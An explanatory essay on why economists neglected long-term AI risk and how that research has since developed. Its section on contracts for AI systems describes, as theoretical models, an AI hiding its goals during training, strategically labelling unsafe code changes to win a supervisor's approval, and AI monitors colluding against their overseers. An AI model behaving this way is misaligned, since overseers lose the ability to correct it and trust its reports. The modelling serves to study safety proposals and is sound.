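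According to Noy and Noy, almost every academic paper in economics has to be one of three kinds:

- **Theory** papers prove results that are as general as possible. This discourages work on a single institution, such as China's regulation of AI research.
- **Causal** papers estimate the effect of one change. They work best for narrow policies and usually need large datasets, most of which cover rich countries and start in the 1980s or 1990s.
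- **Structural** papers combine a model with estimates from data. Noy and Noy think they come closest to what long-term research needs, though they still rely on many assumptions about formulas.

A forecast of growth over the rest of the century fits none of these well, nor does a general account of what drives scientific innovation.

Economists' careers depend heavily on five journals: the *American Economic Review*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy* and the *Review of Economic Studies*. A paper in one of them improves an economist's chance of a permanent post more than any other achievement. Books, new datasets and even papers in *Science* or *Nature* count for much less. The editors come mostly from a few American departments, so a small group decides which questions are interesting. In a survey that Noy and Noy cite, a majority of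 economists wanted riskier and more interdisciplinary research, and more work on important questions even if the causal evidence was weaker.

Noy and Noy also object to discarding evidence that falls short of the causal standard. Suppose a researcher gives a hypothesis a 20 percent chance and then finds three independent pieces of weak evidence, each twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Together they raise the probability to 67 percent, but a researcher who discards each one as too weak stays at 20. This calculation holds only if the pieces are independent. Three anecdotes from the same company may be little better evidence than one, and strict standards protect against counting them as three.

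### Their climate and AI cases

Noy and Noy's main example is the damage formula in Nordhaus's climate model, DICE. They think that economists kept the formula because it was easy to work with, and that economists had too little contact with other disciplines to question the number that sets the size of the damage. Statistical studies of past weather have a related problem, since recent records contain no climate catastrophe.

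Critics accuse economists of promoting carbon taxes while ignoring how hard it is to get voters and politicians to accept high ones. Low estimates of climate damage angered researchers in other fields, and economists lost influence over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

The climate case is less one-sided than this suggests. Stern and Weitzman, who were also economists, attacked the standard models using ordinary economic theory. Martin and Pindyck's paper on averting several catastrophes appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2015. Hard methods did not prevent economists from studying extreme risks, though most chose not to.

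In 2022, Noy and Noy found that most economists studying AI wrote about automation, unemployment and inequality, using a few decades of data. They saw little reward for asking which institutions would protect people if AI began to improve itself rapidly, or how competition between developers affects forecasts of when that might happen. Some prominent economists had written speculative papers on such subjects, but these were all either unpublished or book chapters, which economists tend to see as a place for papers that good journals won't take.

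### Other explanations

Noy and Noy consider two other explanations: economists may never have heard of longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future deserve prominent weight, or they may reject it. Noy and Noy suspect that most hadn't heard of it, and expect economists to be receptive because standard welfare economics already counts everybody's utility.

The other explanation is that economists study what governments and international institutions care about and pay for. Noy and Noy agree that this matters and cite the surge of research on pandemics in 2020 and 2021. But they believe most economists would readily choose one paper in a top journal over a large research grant.

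They offer no evidence that could distinguish their explanation from these. Later events suggest that attention mattered more than they allowed. Their paper came out in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT, and economists' interest in transformative AI has since grown enormously without any obvious change in what journals accept.

They advise winning over senior economists first. Programmes for doctoral students encourage them to do research that could damage their chances of an academic job. Senior economists already have secure posts, and they edit the journals and influence hiring.

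### What economists published next

Noy and Noy wrote that long-term work on AI did not seem poised to enter the leading journals. Within two years, *American Economic Review: Insights*, a respected journal of the American Economic Association but not one of economics' top five, had published two prominent examples. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), which models learning about a dangerous technology, appeared in September 2024. Jones's paper on growth and existential risk appeared the same year.

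The five have published related theory. The Global Priorities Institute's publication list includes papers on discounting in the *American Economic Review* in 2020 and *Econometrica* in 2023, and one on the end of growth under a shrinking population in the *American Economic Review* in 2022. This fits Noy and Noy's view fairly well, because they thought economists already did good work on abstract questions about the long term.

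*The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research book, is the largest collection so far, with sixteen studies by leading economists. They include Jones's paper on spending to reduce AI risk and a chapter by Hadfield and Koh (2025) on an economy of AI agents. The book shows that the subject has become respectable, but it also fits Noy and Noy's claim that such work tended to end up in book chapters.

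Their prediction was therefore too pessimistic about theory, but it has been more accurate for work that mixes forecasts, recent data and argument. The two journal papers also fit their advice about seniority, since Jones and Acemoglu were both famous long before they wrote about AI risk.

### Contracts for AI systems

Contract theory studies how a principal, such as an employer, can get useful work from an agent, such as a salesperson, whose goals differ and whose actions are hard to observe. Economists can apply the same theory to a person and an AI system, with training rewards in place of pay. The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists open questions of this kind.

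In 2015, the economist Gabriel Carroll showed that when a principal doesn't know everything the agent could do, the contract with the best guaranteed result for the principal is linear, meaning it pays the agent a fixed share *s* of output.

1. The principal knows of one project that produces average output *Y* and costs the agent *c*. It would leave the agent with sY − c.
2. The agent will choose another action only if it is at least as rewarding. Since the agent's pay is *s* times output, average output must be at least Y − c/s.
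3. The principal keeps a share 1 − s of this, so the guarantee is (1 − s)(Y − c/s). It is largest when s = √(c/Y).

If *Y* is 100 and *c* is 25, the best share is one half. Average output is then at least 50 and the principal keeps at least 25, whatever else the agent can do.

The proof assumes that output can't fall below zero, so the agent can't do serious harm. Suppose an AI system discovers an action that costs it nothing and yields 200 with 90 percent probability, but otherwise causes a loss of 10,000 that the AI doesn't share. The AI expects a reward of 90 from this action and 25 from the known project, so it takes the gamble. The principal loses 910 on average. UK AISI asks which contract is best when the principal has to balance an AI system's usefulness against the risk of such harm.

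Developers can also change an AI system's goals through training, whereas the employer in ordinary contract theory has to take a worker's goals largely as given. An AI system that knows it is in training may therefore hide its goals so that training doesn't change them.

AI systems that report on their own work raise a related problem. Suppose 30 percent of an AI's code changes are safe, and a supervisor approves a change only if it is at least 50 percent likely to be safe. If the AI's goal is to get as many changes approved as possible, it can label all the safe ones "safe", along with three-sevenths of the unsafe ones. This label covers 60 percent of all changes, and half of those are safe, so the supervisor approves them all, even knowing how the AI chooses its labels. This is a version of a 2011 model by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. UK AISI asks whether limiting the form of an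 AI's messages could make them more informative.

Some safety proposals use AI systems to monitor each other. These proposals would fail if the systems colluded. Two people who can't make binding promises may each gain by betraying the other. But two programs that can read each other's code could both follow the rule "cooperate only if the other program is identical to this one", and neither could then gain by switching to betrayal. This would help AI systems cooperate, including against the people they work for.

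Models like these are useful for finding out which assumptions a safety proposal depends on, so that machine learning researchers can test those assumptions. Economists can't use the models to find out what goals a real AI system has.

### Where economists can do this work

Universities are still the natural place to do theory. Korinek directs the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative at the University of Virginia, and Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The research agenda by Brynjolfsson and colleagues also covers geoeconomics, information flows and decision-making power, so economists who specialise in trade, media or politics can contribute without changing fields.

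AI companies have data that nobody else has. Anthropic's Economic Index and its study of its own hiring both rely on such data. But the researchers' employer has a large financial stake in the findings, and outsiders usually can't check the data.

Governments need economists to value protection against pandemics and other disasters, and changing one discount rate can affect thousands of projects. Governments also pay for outside research. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a £15 million fund, with money from governments, companies and charities, for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The fund offers up to £1 million to researchers across disciplines.

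Forecasting organisations such as the Forecasting Research Institute and Epoch AI need people who can turn vague claims about the economy into questions with checkable answers. Funders such as Coefficient Giving have to compare very different projects, which takes welfare analysis and a good understanding of how estimates go wrong.

### The Global Priorities Institute

The most ambitious attempt to bring this work into universities was the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which opened in 2018. According to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*, the institute began with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors. The Global Priorities Institute's *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* reports that it had 15 full-time researchers by early 2022.

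The institute's philosophers, economists and psychologists wrote about population ethics, discounting, AI and charitable giving. Thorstad, Tarsney and Vivalt worked there. The institute also held 20 academic workshops, ran a summer fellowship for early-career researchers and trained economists before their doctorates. Alumni of the pre-doctoral programme went on to 14 places at universities including Chicago, MIT, Stanford and the London School of Economics. The programme attracted strong students, but these placements don't show how many of them kept working on global priorities.

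The institute closed at the end of July 2025. Its farewell page gives no reason, so the closure is poor evidence about whether this research has a future in universities. Much of the economics on its publication list came from affiliates based elsewhere, including Jones and Trammell, who could continue their work without the institute.

### Career advice and the job market

An online guide, *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, advises economists to work out their moral views, then choose a risk, then a research question. Someone who gives future generations full weight might study extinction, while someone who puts living people first might study unemployment. The guide also warns that economic forecasts have a mixed record and calls humility an economist's first virtue.

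The guide suggests dozens of research questions, such as who should be liable when a company's AI conceals its reasoning from overseers, and how to stop AI wealth from becoming permanently concentrated. AI wrote some of the questions, as the guide discloses, so the list is more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence of what experts consider most important. According to the guide, economists like to study trade-offs, which may make papers about outright catastrophe hard to publish. It gives this as a reason to work on them, because fewer people do. That makes sense for someone with a secure job, but it is risky advice for a student who needs publications to get a job.

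Someone who starts a six-year doctorate in 2027 will finish in 2033, too late to influence decisions made before then. AI may also make skill at deriving results less valuable relative to choosing good questions and realistic assumptions, since it can already solve important open problems in mathematics.

Economists also have quicker ways to start. Korinek's online course on AI includes a short section on long-term issues. *EA Organization Updates* (2025) lists a fellowship from the payments company Stripe that offered at least $10,000 to graduate students and early-career researchers studying the economics of transformative AI.

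People who want an academic post can check recent hiring before committing to a doctorate. The American Economic Association's *Committee on the Job Market* surveys candidates and employers, publishes graphs of job listings, and releases webinars, most recently in October 2026. *Where Do PhD Economists Land?*, by García-Guzmán, covers the first jobs of more than 18,000 graduates from 82 departments between 1990 and 2026. Applicants can use it to see how many of a department's recent graduates became professors and how many went to companies or governments. The data come from the departments' placement pages, so they may leave out graduates whose outcomes a department preferred not to advertise.

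### Does the training help or mislead on AI?

Economists are used to asking why sensible people together produce bad results, which helps them explain why countries spend too little on preventing catastrophes and why AI companies may race even when all of them would prefer to slow down. Noy and Noy add that economists are the least left-wing and most pro-market social scientists, so their blind spots may differ from those of their colleagues. Causal methods are also valuable, since a survey alone would not have revealed that AI slowed down the programmers in METR's first trial.

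Economists' training encourages assumptions that may fail for advanced AI. They tend to treat technology as a tool, expect change to be gradual and estimate their models from the past. Acemoglu's forecast, for example, fixed AI's abilities at roughly their 2023 level. Carroll's contract is safe only if the agent can't cause a disaster. These assumptions are easy to overlook because they are reasonable for most of the problems economists study.

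The same economic methods can predict small or very large effects from AI, depending on what the economist assumes AI will be able to do. Acemoglu forecasts a tiny gain in productivity, while one of Jones and Tonetti's cases ends in explosive growth. Many economists expect less growth from very capable AI than AI experts do, but this range of results suggests that their training itself doesn't push them towards small effects.

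An economist therefore needs to know enough about AI to judge those assumptions, or to work closely with someone who does. Noy and Noy want economists to do some of the "softer" research themselves. They doubt that it would be enough for economists to write the models and leave the qualitative evidence to sociologists and historians.
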